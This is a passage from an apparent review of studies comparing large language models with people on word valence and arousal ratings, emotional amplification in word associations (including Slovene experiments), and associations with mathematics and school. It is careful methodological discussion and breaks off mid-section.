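*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model's correlation with human ratings cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. If we take Warriner and colleagues' split-half correlations as reliabilities, this limit is 0.95 for valence and 0.83 for arousal. Some of the gap between the valence and arousal correlations is therefore due to noisier human ratings of arousal.

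In a check reported in the same paper, about 20 people rated 100 words chosen to cover a wide range of valence, and about 20 rated 100 words chosen to cover a wide range of arousal. The model's estimates correlated above 0.9 with both sets of new ratings. The wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach, because telling a very exciting word from a very calming one is much easier than ranking words that are all moderately exciting.

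In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) gave models a harder test, with 695 words that children learn early. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two large Llama 3.1 models to rate the words on 21 features, ranging from valence to how strongly a word suggests babies. They put all 695 words into one prompt, shuffled the order each time, and averaged ten runs. For concreteness (how directly a word refers to something people can perceive), all four models correlated above 0.82 with people. For arousal, all four were below 0.45, far under the ceiling of 0.83 for the full lexicon. They then grouped the features by how well the models reproduced them, and considered valence fairly reliable and arousal and dominance among the worst.

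The feelings that early-learned words evoke may vary less, which would lower both the ceiling and the correlation. Rating hundreds of words in one reply may also be harder than rating one at a time. Either way, the correlation for arousal on one set of words is a poor guide to the correlation on another. It is therefore safer to use human ratings when measuring how a model's associations differ in arousal from people's.

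### Exaggerated relationships between features

Even when a model's individual ratings look reasonable, it can exaggerate how strongly features are related. Hagihara and Miyazawa correlated each feature with the age at which children learn to say the words, as reported by parents. The correlation for valence was 0.18 with people's ratings and 0.30 with GPT-4o's. For association with babies, it was −0.29 with people's ratings and −0.52 with GPT-4o's. Across the 21 features, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both tended to overstate these correlations, while the two Llama models showed no significant tendency to.

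Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that random noise in the human ratings may have weakened their correlations. For valence, noise alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. If GPT-4o's 0.30 were the true value, human ratings with a reliability of 0.91 should still give about 0.29, well above the 0.18 found, although the reliability may be lower for these particular words. Noise cannot explain the results for arousal. People's ratings were almost unrelated to age of learning (−0.03), while the correlation was −0.25 for GPT-4o and +0.25 for GPT-4o mini, so at least one of the models' correlations must have the wrong sign.

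Research on associations often asks how valence relates to something else, such as a student's anxiety or a social group's status. If a model produces the valence ratings, part of the observed relationship may come from the model's own association between the two.

### How a high correlation can hide extreme ratings

A correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It does not show whether the numbers are the same. Suppose that a model doubles the distance of every human rating from the midpoint of 5:

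| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D | Word E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

These invented ratings have a perfect correlation of 1, yet the model rates every word except C as more extreme than people do. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation stays the same if you multiply a whole set of ratings by a positive number or add a constant to it. The rank (Spearman) correlation depends only on the order of the words, so even more kinds of change leave it the same. GPT-4's ratings of motion verbs had a rank correlation of 0.96 with people's, despite the gap of 1.42 points for slow verbs.

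The same stretch appears in mean response valence. If people's responses to a cue have a mean of 4, the same responses scored with the model's ratings have a mean of 3. Every cue would show amplification, and none of it would come from the model's choice of words.

Real models can stretch or compress a scale. In an example from Conde and colleagues, people rated the concreteness of *bicycle* 6.81 and *bid* 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o rated them 7 and 2.96, a wider gap, while the small Llama 3.2 3B rated them 4.73 and 4.50, almost no gap. Hagihara and Miyazawa compared the whole distribution of ratings as well as the order of the words, and found that models often kept the order but stretched or compressed the scale. GPT-4o mini's ratings of how easily an adult can physically interact with a thing had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, but a clearly different distribution.

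Averaging may partly explain why models' ratings look more extreme than people's. When half of the raters give a word 8 and half give it 2, the published score is 5, though nobody rated it as neutral. A model that always gives the word an 8 looks extreme next to that average, even though half of the raters gave the same score. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times and found that its ratings of a given item varied less than people's, and Hagihara and Miyazawa found the same over ten runs. Disagreement therefore pulls a model's average towards the middle less than it pulls people's.

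Researchers can check for stretching by comparing the averages and spread of the two sets of ratings, or by plotting one set against the other. Correcting it is harder. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave the models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as a guide and saw no clear improvement on the remaining words. Scoring both people's and the model's responses with the same human lexicon avoids the problem, but it leaves out the model's own ratings.

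### Differences between models

If one model rates its associations more negatively than another, it may have a general habit of giving low numbers, or it may dislike particular words. Kriegmair and Wulff tried to separate the two. They asked ten open models, with between 14 and 235 billion parameters, to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They then treated each rating as a sum:

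rating = overall average + consensus on the word + the model's general shift + the model's view of this word + noise

In an invented example, the overall average rating is 5, and the average for *dentist* across models is 1.5 points lower. One model rates everything 0.5 points higher than the others do, but rates *dentist* 1 point lower than these effects predict. With 0.2 points of noise, its rating is 5 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 3.2. The 0.5-point shift reflects how the model uses the scale in general, and the 1-point difference specific to *dentist* is what Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy.

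Averaged over the 14 properties, idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variation in ratings. It was smallest for valence, at 4.8%, compared with 22.6% for arousal. The models therefore largely agree on which words are pleasant, so the choice of model should matter less for valence than for arousal. Some of this difference may come from how the two properties were measured. For valence, the researchers had the models rate how positive and how negative each word was on two short scales, then subtracted one rating from the other. For arousal, they used Warriner and colleagues' original scale, in which 1 means excited and 9 means calm. If some models reversed this scale for some words, as some people seem to do with rating scales, the error would count as idiosyncrasy.

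The equation also has no separate term for extremeness. A model that exaggerates in both directions may have no general shift, because its high and low ratings cancel out. Its exaggeration then goes into the term for individual words, where it looks like differences in how the model rates particular words. The low figure for valence suggests that the ten models differ little in how far they exaggerate, but they could still all exaggerate compared with people.

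Agreement among models also doesn't show that they agree with people. Averaged over the 14 properties, each model's correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67. These averages include properties that are hard for models, so they don't measure agreement on valence alone.

### Emotional information in the associations

All these studies ask a model for a number. A model could rate words well and still give associations that carry little emotion, because rating and associating are different tasks. Models also hold some emotional information internally, even when they are not asked to do either task. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) examined the lists of numbers that represent words inside GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They measured whether each word's list was more similar to those of 25 pleasant words or to those of 25 unpleasant ones. After they removed two components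 that obscured the meaning, the scores from one of the middle layers correlated at 0.87 with human valence ratings.

To find out how much of this information appears in the associations, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried to predict word ratings from associations alone. They used the human Small World of Words norms and the three sets of model responses in the LLM World of Words. The method relies on the idea that words with similar associations tend to have similar tones. If *funeral* and *grief* both lead to *death*, *sad* and *tears*, the rating of *grief* is a good guess for the rating of *funeral*.

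Zhang and Ma first weighted each association by how much more often it occurred than chance would predict. This keeps a response that follows almost every cue from making all cues look alike. The weight, called positive pointwise mutual information, is

weight(*c*, *r*) = the larger of 0 and log[p(*c*, *r*) ÷ (p(*c*) × p(*r*))]

where p(*c*, *r*) is the share of all cue–response pairs that consist of *c* and *r*, and p(*c*) and p(*r*) are the shares that include each one. They then compared the weighted associations of every pair of words, found each word's *k* closest neighbours, and averaged the neighbours' human ratings. The word's own rating played no part in its prediction. They tried several values of *k* and kept the one that worked best for each set of associations.

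The table shows the correlation between the predicted and the actual human ratings. The emotion results cover 8,725 words and the concreteness results 10,662.

| | People's associations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.770 | 0.795 |
| Arousal | 0.687 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.615 |
| Dominance | 0.747 | 0.703 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| Concreteness | 0.863 | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.833 |

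People's associations gave the best predictions in every row. For valence, their correlation with the ratings was 0.046 higher than Mistral's (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.052) and 0.089 higher than Llama's (0.082 to 0.097). Predictions from people's associations account for 74% of the variation in valence ratings (the squared correlation), compared with 59% to 66% for the models'. The models' associations therefore hold most of the information about valence that people's do.

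The order of the results doesn't fit the obvious explanation, which is the models' lower variety. Llama, the most varied of the three, did worst in every row, and Haiku, the least varied, came between the other two on emotion. Llama may have done worst because some of its unusual links are poor associations that make unrelated words look similar.

People's associations predict valence and concreteness almost equally well, so comparing the models' losses on the two helps to show whether their associations lack emotional information in particular or are less informative in general. Mistral loses 0.046 for valence and 0.042 for concreteness, and Llama loses 0.089 and 0.087, so their associations seem to be less informative about words in general. Only Haiku loses clearly more for valence (0.064) than for concreteness (0.030), which suggests that its associations leave out some emotional information.

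Human associations may have an advantage because they draw on more than language. In *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021) predicted which words people would judge to be similar, using either records of which words occur together in large collections of text or human word associations. Adding information about emotion and appearance improved the predictions from text more than those from associations. This suggests that human associations already contain some of the emotional and visual information that the text lacked. However, the text-based methods were much simpler than today's language models, and GPT-4's ratings show that a model trained mostly on text can learn a great deal about valence.

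Zhang and Ma's test measures how much emotional information the associations hold. It cannot show whether they are too negative or too positive, because it uses only the ratings of neighbouring cues, not those of the responses. If a model gave more negative responses than people to every cue, but still gave similar responses to similar cues, the predictions could be just as accurate. Measuring the direction of a model's bias requires the mean valence of its responses, or another measure that scores the responses themselves.

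## Associations to positive and negative words

The most direct comparison of how people and language models respond to emotional words is in Slovene. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) asked three models for associations to 20 pleasant and 20 unpleasant cues and compared the valence of the answers with that of human responses. They concluded that models tend to amplify the emotion of the cue, though their figures support this more strongly for unpleasant cues than for pleasant ones. They suggest that models and people differ because people often answer with antonyms and models almost never do, but antonyms probably account for only part of the difference.

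### The Slovene experiment

The human responses come from *Word association norms for Slovenian SWOW-SL 1.0* (Brglez, Vintar and De Deyne, 2024), the Slovene branch of the Small World of Words project. The norms cover 1,000 cues. About 20 people gave up to three responses to each cue, compared with 100 people per cue in the English norms.

Vintar and Javoršek kept the 20 cues with the highest valence in a Slovene lexicon and the 20 with the lowest. The positive cues include the Slovene words for *happy*, *freedom*, *winner* and *holiday*, and the negative ones include *death*, *violence*, *pain* and *betray*. Some are much milder, such as *agreement*, *female*, *patient* and *complaint*. The norms contain few extreme words because the project team took its cues from common vocabulary, as Brglez, Vintar and Žagar (2024) explain in *How Human-Like are Word Associations in Generative Models*.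 Several cues also overlap in meaning. The positive list has both *mom* and *mother*, and the negative list has *danger* and *dangerous* as well as *death* and *die*.

The three models were Meta's Llama 3.3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GaMS-9B. Llama 3.3 is an open model with 70 billion parameters. GaMS-9B is a smaller model that a centre at the University of Ljubljana built by training Google's Gemma 2 further on Slovene and related languages. The researchers asked each model "What does the word X remind you of?" and told it to give only three associations. They included no examples and did not ask for creativity, because they wanted the task to resemble the human one.

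They scored the responses with the same lexicon, SloEmoLex, in which 0 is extremely negative, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is extremely positive. Brglez, Caporusso and colleagues (2024) compiled it by attaching scores from the first version of Mohammad's English lexicon to Slovene translations, so the scores are not Slovene speakers' ratings. The compilers kept machine translations for 3,273 of the 19,998 entries. A word that is more pleasant in Slovene than in English, or that was badly translated by machine, therefore has the wrong score. Such errors would cancel out if people and models gave the same words, but most of their words differed.

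### How large the amplification is

To compare the models on one scale, we can divide the distance between a model's mean valence and neutral by the same distance for people:

amplification ratio = (model mean − 0.5) ÷ (human mean − 0.5)

A ratio above 1 means the model's associations are on the same side of neutral as people's but further from it, while a ratio between 0 and 1 means they are on the same side but closer. The means in the table are from Vintar and Javoršek, and the ratios are calculated from them.

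| | People | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GaMS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valence, positive cues | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Mean valence, negative cues | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Amplification ratio, positive cues | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Amplification ratio, negative cues | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

For negative cues, all three models gave clearly more unpleasant associations than people did. For positive cues, Llama and Claude gave slightly more pleasant associations than people did, while GaMS gave slightly less pleasant ones. The claim that models amplify emotion is therefore better supported for negative words.

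The ratios make the contrast between positive and negative cues look larger than it is. Human responses to negative cues were 0.13 from neutral, compared with 0.23 for positive cues, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. In absolute terms, responses from Claude and Llama were 0.05 higher than people's for positive cues and 0.08 lower for negative ones. The ratios also depend on treating 0.5 as neutral. If neutral were 0.55, to allow for ordinary vocabulary being slightly positive, Claude's ratios would be about 1.3 for positive cues and 1.4 for negative ones.

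The difference between a model's two means avoids this problem because it needs no neutral point. People's responses to positive cues scored on average 0.36 higher than their responses to negative cues. The difference was 0.49 for Llama and Claude (about 1.4 times the human figure) and 0.46 for GaMS (about 1.3 times), so all three models separated pleasant from unpleasant cues more sharply than people did. GaMS's responses were also more negative overall. The midpoint between its two means was 0.48, compared with 0.55 for people and about 0.54 for the other two models. This shift explains how GaMS can have both the highest ratio for negative cues and the lowest for positive ones.

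Amplification here means that the models' responses are more extreme than people's, not necessarily than the cues. Vintar and Javoršek chose cues with extreme scores, and people usually respond to such cues with more neutral words. A model whose responses moved less towards neutral would have a ratio above 1 even if every response were milder than its cue. The study doesn't report the average valence of the cues, so readers can't tell whether the models' responses were more emotional than the cues or only less neutral than people's.

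### Could antonyms explain the difference?

Vintar and Javoršek suggest that people's averages are closer to neutral because people often respond with antonyms. Someone who answers *death* with *life*, for example, raises the average for a negative cue. They write that the models almost never do this. They base this claim on reading through the responses and give no counts.

A rough calculation shows how common antonyms would have to be. Suppose that Claude gave no antonyms, and that people's responses were just like Claude's except that a share *a* of them were antonyms. Suppose also that an antonym of a negative cue is as pleasant as Claude's average response to a positive cue (0.78), and that an antonym of a positive cue is as unpleasant as its average response to a negative one (0.29). For negative cues, the human mean would then be

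0.37 = (1 − *a*) × 0.29 + *a* × 0.78

which gives *a* = 0.08 ÷ 0.49, or about 16%. For positive cues, the same reasoning gives 0.05 ÷ 0.49, or about 10%. These figures are an illustration, not measured rates. More extreme antonyms would lower them, but only to a point. Even if every antonym of a negative cue had the highest possible score of 1, people would need to give antonyms 11% of the time.

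For GaMS, the calculation gives 26% for negative cues. It gives no sensible answer for positive cues, because people's responses were more pleasant than the model's, and extra antonyms would have made people's responses less pleasant.

Measured antonym rates in English are much lower. In *FAMWA*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2025) classified a random sample of cues and first responses from the English norms, using only pairs that at least three people had produced. Of the 1,290 pairs they kept for their main tests, 26 (2%) were antonyms, and about ten times as many were synonyms. In *WAX*, Liu, Cohn and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain each association in a sentence and had other people label the relationship. Of the 725 hand-labelled cases, 8 (1%) were antonyms.

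The second figure may be too low because Liu and colleagues left out explanations that followed a fixed pattern, and "X is the opposite of Y" is an obvious way to explain an antonym. They found another 76 antonyms by searching the explanations for the word *opposite*. Adding those raises the share to about 5% of all 1,602 labelled cases, although the automatic search favoured relationships with easily recognized wording.

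Neither study rules out a rate of 16% for the Slovene cues. Both used general vocabulary, and many ordinary nouns, such as *table*, have no antonym, while *happy*, *healthy*, *dangerous* and *bad* all do. The English figures also count distinct pairs or explanations without weighting them by how many people gave each response, and antonyms can be very popular responses, as *right* is for *left*. If 2% of pairs are antonyms, they will make up 16% of responses when the average antonym pair is about nine times as popular as the average other pair. That ratio is high but possible for a set of cues with obvious opposites.

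### Evidence from the positive and negative labels

Vintar and Javoršek's own data provide a more direct check. Besides valence scores, SloEmoLex labels many words as positive or negative, and the researchers report the share of responses with each label.

| | People | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GaMS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cues: marked positive | 53% | 41% | 72% | 53% |
| Positive cues: marked negative | 11% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
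| Negative cues: marked positive | 7% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Negative cues: marked negative | 47% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

An antonym of a negative cue should normally be a positive word, so if 16% of people's responses to negative cues were antonyms, about 16% should have the positive label. Only 7% did, which is 4 percentage points more than Claude and no more than GaMS. People differed more from the models in their share of negative responses, which was 47% compared with 58% for every model. Most of that difference therefore came from people giving more words with neither label.

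This check could miss antonyms, because some words in the lexicon have no positive or negative label and some responses are not in the lexicon at all. But the antonyms of common words tend to be common too, so a lexicon of 20,000 entries is likely to include them. The labels also can't show whether people chose milder negative words than the models did, which would raise people's average without any antonyms.

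A response can also be less negative than its cue without being an antonym. In the study, the models responded to *dangerous* with words close in meaning, such as *risky*, *hazardous* and *danger*, while people named things that can be dangerous (*man*, *dog* and *human*). *Dog* is a much more pleasant word than *dangerous*. Vintar and Javoršek say that people's responses to such cues are partly motivated by the underlying emotion. If so, a frightening memory of a dog can produce a response that the lexicon scores as pleasant.

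English data give this account some support. In their study of temperature, Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the concreteness of cues and first responses. Both people and models tended to answer abstract cues with more concrete words, but the shift was larger for people. Many emotional cues, including *truth*, *freedom* and *danger*, are abstract, and a concrete response may be more neutral. However, *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports that in association chains, where each response becomes the next cue, the models' words were more concrete than people's at every step.

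It is also uncertain how widely the models' preference for words with similar meanings applies. Vintar and Javoršek describe it as consistent with the earlier Slovene study by Brglez, Vintar and Žagar, but that study found similar proportions of each response category in people and models, apart from a large number of responses with no recognizable link to the cue. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* found that models, like people, gave more syntagmatic responses (*dog* and *bark*) than paradigmatic ones (*dog* and *cat*). Responses in the English Mistral norms also tended to be words that occur alongside the cue. If the Slovene models kept the tone of their cues by giving near-synonyms, models that give fewer near-synonyms may amplify that tone less.

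An inability to recognize antonyms is unlikely to explain why they are missing from the models' associations. When Rodriguez and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the pairs in *FAMWA*, it recognized antonyms better than any other relationship. A model could therefore do much of the counting of antonyms in large sets of human and model associations, which would settle how much antonyms matter.

### Personal and playful responses

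The title of the Slovene study comes from a person who answered the cue *resnica* (truth) with the rhyme *ni plenica* (no diaper). Another person answered *happy* with *pot*, from a Slovene rhyme that pairs a happy ending with a broken pot. A third answered *happy* with *string*, probably because of an old Slovene film about a boy and his dog whose title translates as "happiness on a string". Other responses included a line from an Abba song for *winner*, *sleepless* for *mom*, and "why are bananas yellow" for *death*.

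Vintar and Javoršek found few surprising responses in the models' output, and they describe the models as much more predictable than people. Llama's surprises included *Australia*, *Cinderella* and a word that seems to come from Croatian. Claude answered *defeat* with *nezmaga*, an invented word meaning "non-victory". This is roughly the cue's antonym with a negative prefix, so it keeps the cue's unpleasant meaning. In the 2024 study, Brglez, Vintar and Žagar trained three older models on human associations. Between 47% and 61% of the model responses they checked had no recognizable link to the cue, compared with 11% for people.

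The playful responses also affect the measurement of emotion. In isolation, *string* and *pot* are neutral words, so they pull the human average for *happy* towards the middle, though the film and the rhyme are both about happiness. Someone answered *shot* with *Sarajevo*, probably thinking of the siege in the 1990s. A lexicon would probably omit the name or treat it as neutral, but the association is grim. Scoring words without their context may therefore partly explain why the human responses in the Slovene results appear moderate. This is less of a problem for the models, because most of their responses have an obvious link to the cue and an emotion that is clear from the word alone. Having participants rate the emotion of their own responses would show how much of the difference between humans and models remains.

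### How certain the results are

Vintar and Javoršek call their finding tentative and say that 40 cues are too few to generalize from. The paper has no significance tests and no measure of how much the results vary between cues. If the gap between a model and people varied from cue to cue with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap over 20 cues would extend about 0.07 in each direction. Claude's gap of 0.05 for positive cues could then easily be due to chance, while its gap of 0.08 for negative cues would fall just outside the range expected by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval would extend 0.09 in each direction, and only GaMS's gap of 0.12 for negative cues would fall clearly outside that range.

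The three models' agreement on negative cues is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were given the same 20 cues and compared with the same human responses. If people happened to give unusually mild answers to a few of those cues, every model would look more negative by comparison.

The small number of responses is another limitation. The overlap between people's and models' associations was 23.33% for Claude, 18.33% for Llama and 14.17% for GaMS. These percentages match 28, 22 and 17 responses out of 120, the total that 40 cues with three responses each would give. Each model's average for positive or negative cues would then be based on at most 60 words. The overlap figures also don't establish a ranking of the models. The largest difference, between Claude and GaMS, has a p-value of about 0.07 in a simple test that treats the responses as independent, so chance could plausibly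 explain it.

Low overlap does not mean that the models did badly. Vintar and Javoršek note that two groups of people typically overlap by no more than 40%. In an early version of the Slovene norms, with only 8 to 10 people per cue, Brglez, Vintar and Žagar split the human responses to each cue into two groups and found that 24% of the responses in one group matched the other. This figure is not exactly comparable with Claude's 23%, because the cues and the counting method were different, but it shows how little people agree when the sample is small.

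The models' lower variety alone could also produce some amplification, because each model gave only three words per cue, while the human average includes the unusual answers of about 20 people. Comparing each model's three words with the three most popular human responses to the same cue would control for this. If the gap disappeared, the models would be less varied than a group of people but no more extreme than a typical person.

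The lexicon's coverage adds uncertainty, especially for Llama. Llama's responses to positive cues had a higher mean valence than people's (0.78 against 0.73), but a smaller share were labelled positive (41% against 53%). Claude's responses had the same mean as Llama's, but 72% were labelled positive. The most likely explanation is that many of Llama's words have no label, perhaps because they are rare, misspelled or borrowed from a related language. If those words also lack valence scores, Llama's mean describes only part of its output.

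Missing scores are less likely to explain the whole gap for negative cues. Even if every unscored human response had the lowest possible valence on the 0 to 1 scale, at least 22% of the human responses would have to be unscored to lower the human mean from 0.37 to Claude's 0.29. The unusual human phrases that a lexicon omits, such as the question about bananas, are often neutral. Scoring them would move the human mean closer to 0.5 and make the amplification look larger.

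### Other languages and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison in another language or with a model released in 2026. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions of Claude and Llama that Vintar and Javoršek used, so the results may not hold for current chatbots.

The closest follow-up is also Slovene. In August 2026, Vrabl, Vintar and Brglez (2026) released WAX-sl, a dataset of 1,261 human associations, each with a sentence explaining it. Nine linguistics students supplied the responses, and trained annotators labelled the type of relationship for 700 of them. Vrabl's master's thesis compares these associations with those of Gemma 3, GaMS and Magistral Small. The dataset could provide a first estimate of how often Slovene speakers give antonyms. It is less suited to measuring amplification because it has no valence scores. Its 100 cues are also a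 random sample of common words, balanced by word class instead of emotion.

Researchers could already run a much larger test in English. The LLM World of Words, the human norms and Warriner and colleagues' ratings would let them compute the amplification ratio for thousands of cues, from mildly to extremely emotional, and check whether it is higher for negative words.

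## How models frame mathematics and school

Vintar and Javoršek used one shared lexicon to score the words given by people and models. In research on school subjects, people and models usually rate their own words instead. Nearly all of this research comes from the cognitive scientist Massimo Stella and his collaborators, most of them in Italy.

In 2023 tests, GPT-3 and ChatGPT associated *math* with mostly negative words, much as a group of Italian high-school students had done, while GPT-4 gave few negative words. In later studies, models playing the part of students often reproduced a group's dislike of a subject, but the link between an individual student's associations and anxiety was weak or missing. The studies' design may explain part of that gap.

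### Behavioural forma mentis networks

A behavioural forma mentis network is an association network in which every word has a positive, neutral or negative label. *Forma mentis* is Latin for mindset, and "behavioural" means that the links come from an association task rather than written text. Stella, de Nigris and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Forma mentis networks quantify crucial differences in STEM perception* to compare 159 final-year students at three Italian high schools with 59 early-career researchers in scientific fields.

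Each participant had ten minutes to give three associations for each of 50 cues. After a short break, they rated every cue and response from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with blanks counted as neutral. The students rated *science* positively. Unlike the researchers, they rated *mathematics* and *physics* negatively and linked both subjects to other negative words.

To turn ratings into labels, Stella's group compares a word's ratings with all the other ratings from the same source, which can be a group of people or a model. They use the Kruskal-Wallis test, which puts all the ratings in order from lowest to highest and replaces each one with its rank. Tied ratings share an average rank. The test then checks whether the word's average rank differs from the average rank of everything else by more than chance would usually produce. Its statistic is

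*H* = 12 ÷ (*N*(*N* + 1)) × sum over both sets of *n* × (average rank − (*N* + 1)/2)²

where *N* is the total number of ratings and *n* is the number in each set. A further adjustment allows for ties.

In this invented example, two sources give *exam* the same five ratings, but one usually gives high ratings and the other low ones.

| | Generous source | Harsh source |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of *exam* | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
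| All other ratings | ten 4s and ten 5s | ten 2s and ten 3s |
| Average rank of *exam* ratings | 5 | 20 |
| Average rank of other ratings | 15 | 11.25 |
| *H* after adjusting for ties | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Label for *exam* | negative | positive |

The average rating of *exam* is 3.4 in both columns, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 3. The word is still labeled negative for the source with generally higher ratings, because "negative" in this research means lower than the source's usual rating.

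The label also depends on the other words the source rated. An ordinary word can come out as negative when the other cues are mostly pleasant, or as positive when they include *panic* and *failure*. Stella's group also uses a lenient threshold of 0.1, so a word whose ratings are no different from the rest has about a 10% chance of being labeled positive or negative. In the later studies, any word with fewer than three ratings counts as neutral, which makes rare responses look unemotional whatever their ratings.

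The frame valence of a concept is the most common label among the words linked to it. If people link *school* to *exam* (negative), *homework* (negative), *desk* (neutral) and *friends* (positive), its frame valence is negative, even when they rate *school* itself positively. Each linked word counts once, no matter how many people gave it.

### *Math* in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4* (Abramski, Citraro and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to three OpenAI models, now long out of date, two years before the LLM World of Words. The ten cues were *math*, *physics*, *science*, *teacher*, *scientist*, *school*, *biology*, *art*, *chemistry* and *STEM* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The prompt asked for three words that came to mind and a rating of each from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated it until they had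 at least 159 responses per cue, to match the 159 high-school students from 2019. They also asked each model to rate the cues.

In the journal version, published in June 2023, Abramski and colleagues identify the ChatGPT model as GPT-3.5 Turbo and say they gave it no persona. The table shows the results for *math*.

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of *math* (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
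| Label of *math* | negative | negative | neutral | negative |
| Different words in the frame | 30 | 134 | 149 | 48 |
| Positive words | 6% | 18% | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral words | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |
| Negative words | 61% | 50% | 10% | 46% |

GPT-3 and ChatGPT rated *math* about as low as the students did and gave a somewhat larger share of negative associations. GPT-3 linked *math* to *boring*, *tedious* and *exasperating*, and ChatGPT linked it to *stressful*, *overwhelming* and *dreadful*. GPT-4 gave far fewer negative words, though these still included *anxiety*, *intimidating* and *struggle*.

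Abramski and colleagues list GPT-4's frame valence for *math* as positive, although neutral is the most common label in the frame. Their label fits a rule that ignores neutral words and compares the numbers of positive and negative ones. Stella and colleagues describe both this rule and the majority rule, which would make the frame neutral. The other three frames are negative under both rules. GPT-4's frame was clearly less negative than the students', but whether it reversed their polarity or was neutral depends on the rule used.

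GPT-4's associations with *math* seem too positive compared with those of teenagers, but fairly typical compared with those of scientists. Abramski and colleagues point out that they were close to the associations of the researchers in the 2019 study, who viewed the subject positively.

### Emotional words and technical words

The students' negative associations differed in kind from GPT-3's. Abramski and colleagues counted the words in each frame that were missing from a lexicon of words people connect with emotions such as fear and joy. These missing words, most of which are technical terms, made up 84% of the students' frame, compared with 37% for GPT-3, 56% for ChatGPT and 74% for GPT-4.

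The students rated 43% of the non-emotional words in their frame negatively. These make up about 17 of the frame's 22 negative words, so most of the negativity came from a dislike of technical vocabulary. By the same calculation, only about 5 of GPT-3's 18 negative words were non-emotional. The rest were emotional words, presumably ones like *boring* and *frustrating*. GPT-4 rated 39% of its non-emotional words positively, 51% neutrally and 10% negatively, according to the paper's table. The paper's text mistakenly swaps the positive and neutral figures.

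The prompt may explain some of this. The sentence that requested words also included a request to rate "the sentiment the word inspires in you", which may have favoured words like *tedious* over words like *fraction*, whereas the students wrote all their associations before they rated any of them. But all three models had the same prompt, so it alone can't explain why GPT-4 gave so many more technical words than GPT-3.

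Other differences between the tests make the comparison with students less exact. The students answered in Italian and the models in English. The 2019 researchers drew 40 of each student's 50 cues at random from a pool of 390, so only six of the ten model cues were among those that every student saw. The pool came from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as complex systems, biology and psychology. The students' ratings of *math* were therefore compared with their ratings of a broad vocabulary, while the models' were compared only with their ratings of words about school, science and art.

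The frame sizes are harder still to compare. Abramski and colleagues conclude that newer models have richer associations with *math*, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave more varied responses than the students. They count 48 different words for the students, but Gariboldi and colleagues, using data from the same 159 students, count 100 words linked to *mathematics*. The smaller count may leave out associations that only one student gave, since the 2019 study built one network with those associations and one without. The frames of ChatGPT and GPT-4 include associations given only once. If the students' frame had 100 words, the models' frames would be less than one and a half times as large, rather than about three times as large.

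### *School*, *teacher* and the other cues

The models' associations with *school* were also partly negative, but this depended more on how the words were rated than on the words themselves. ChatGPT linked *school* to *knowledge* and *education*, which it rated positively, and to *detention*, *algebra*, *lunch* and *cafeteria food*, which it rated negatively. Abramski and colleagues placed the same responses on the map of valence and arousal using human ratings from the first version of Mohammad's lexicon, and most fell in the pleasant and calming region. People would therefore find the list milder than ChatGPT's own ratings suggest.

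For *math*, the human ratings confirmed more of the negativity. Several of GPT-3's words were rated unpleasant and exciting, as words for anxiety are. ChatGPT's responses were spread between unpleasant, exciting words and pleasant, calm ones.

GPT-4's improvement was also smaller for *school* than for *math*. Its associations with *school* were about as mixed as ChatGPT's and included *frustrating*, *exam*, *anxiety* and *boredom*. It also gave *bullying*, which neither older model had. For *teacher*, the biggest change came between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 rated the word negatively and linked it to *authoritarian* and *know-it-all* as well as *caring* and *mentor*, while most of ChatGPT's associations were positive.

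A negative frame doesn't always reflect a negative attitude towards a subject. GPT-3's unpleasant associations with *chemistry* included *poison*, *pungent* and *acrid*, which describe things chemists work with. Its unpleasant associations with *physics* were *hard*, *difficult* and *complicated*, which describe the experience of studying it. Frame valence counts both kinds of word the same way, so the share of negative words is hard to interpret without reading them.

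### Anxiety in real and simulated students

The 2023 study compared a model with students as a group, while Ciringione and colleagues examined whether an individual student's associations can predict that student's anxiety about mathematics. They studied two samples of psychology students at the University of Trento, with 70 and 57 people, and 300 simulated students from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

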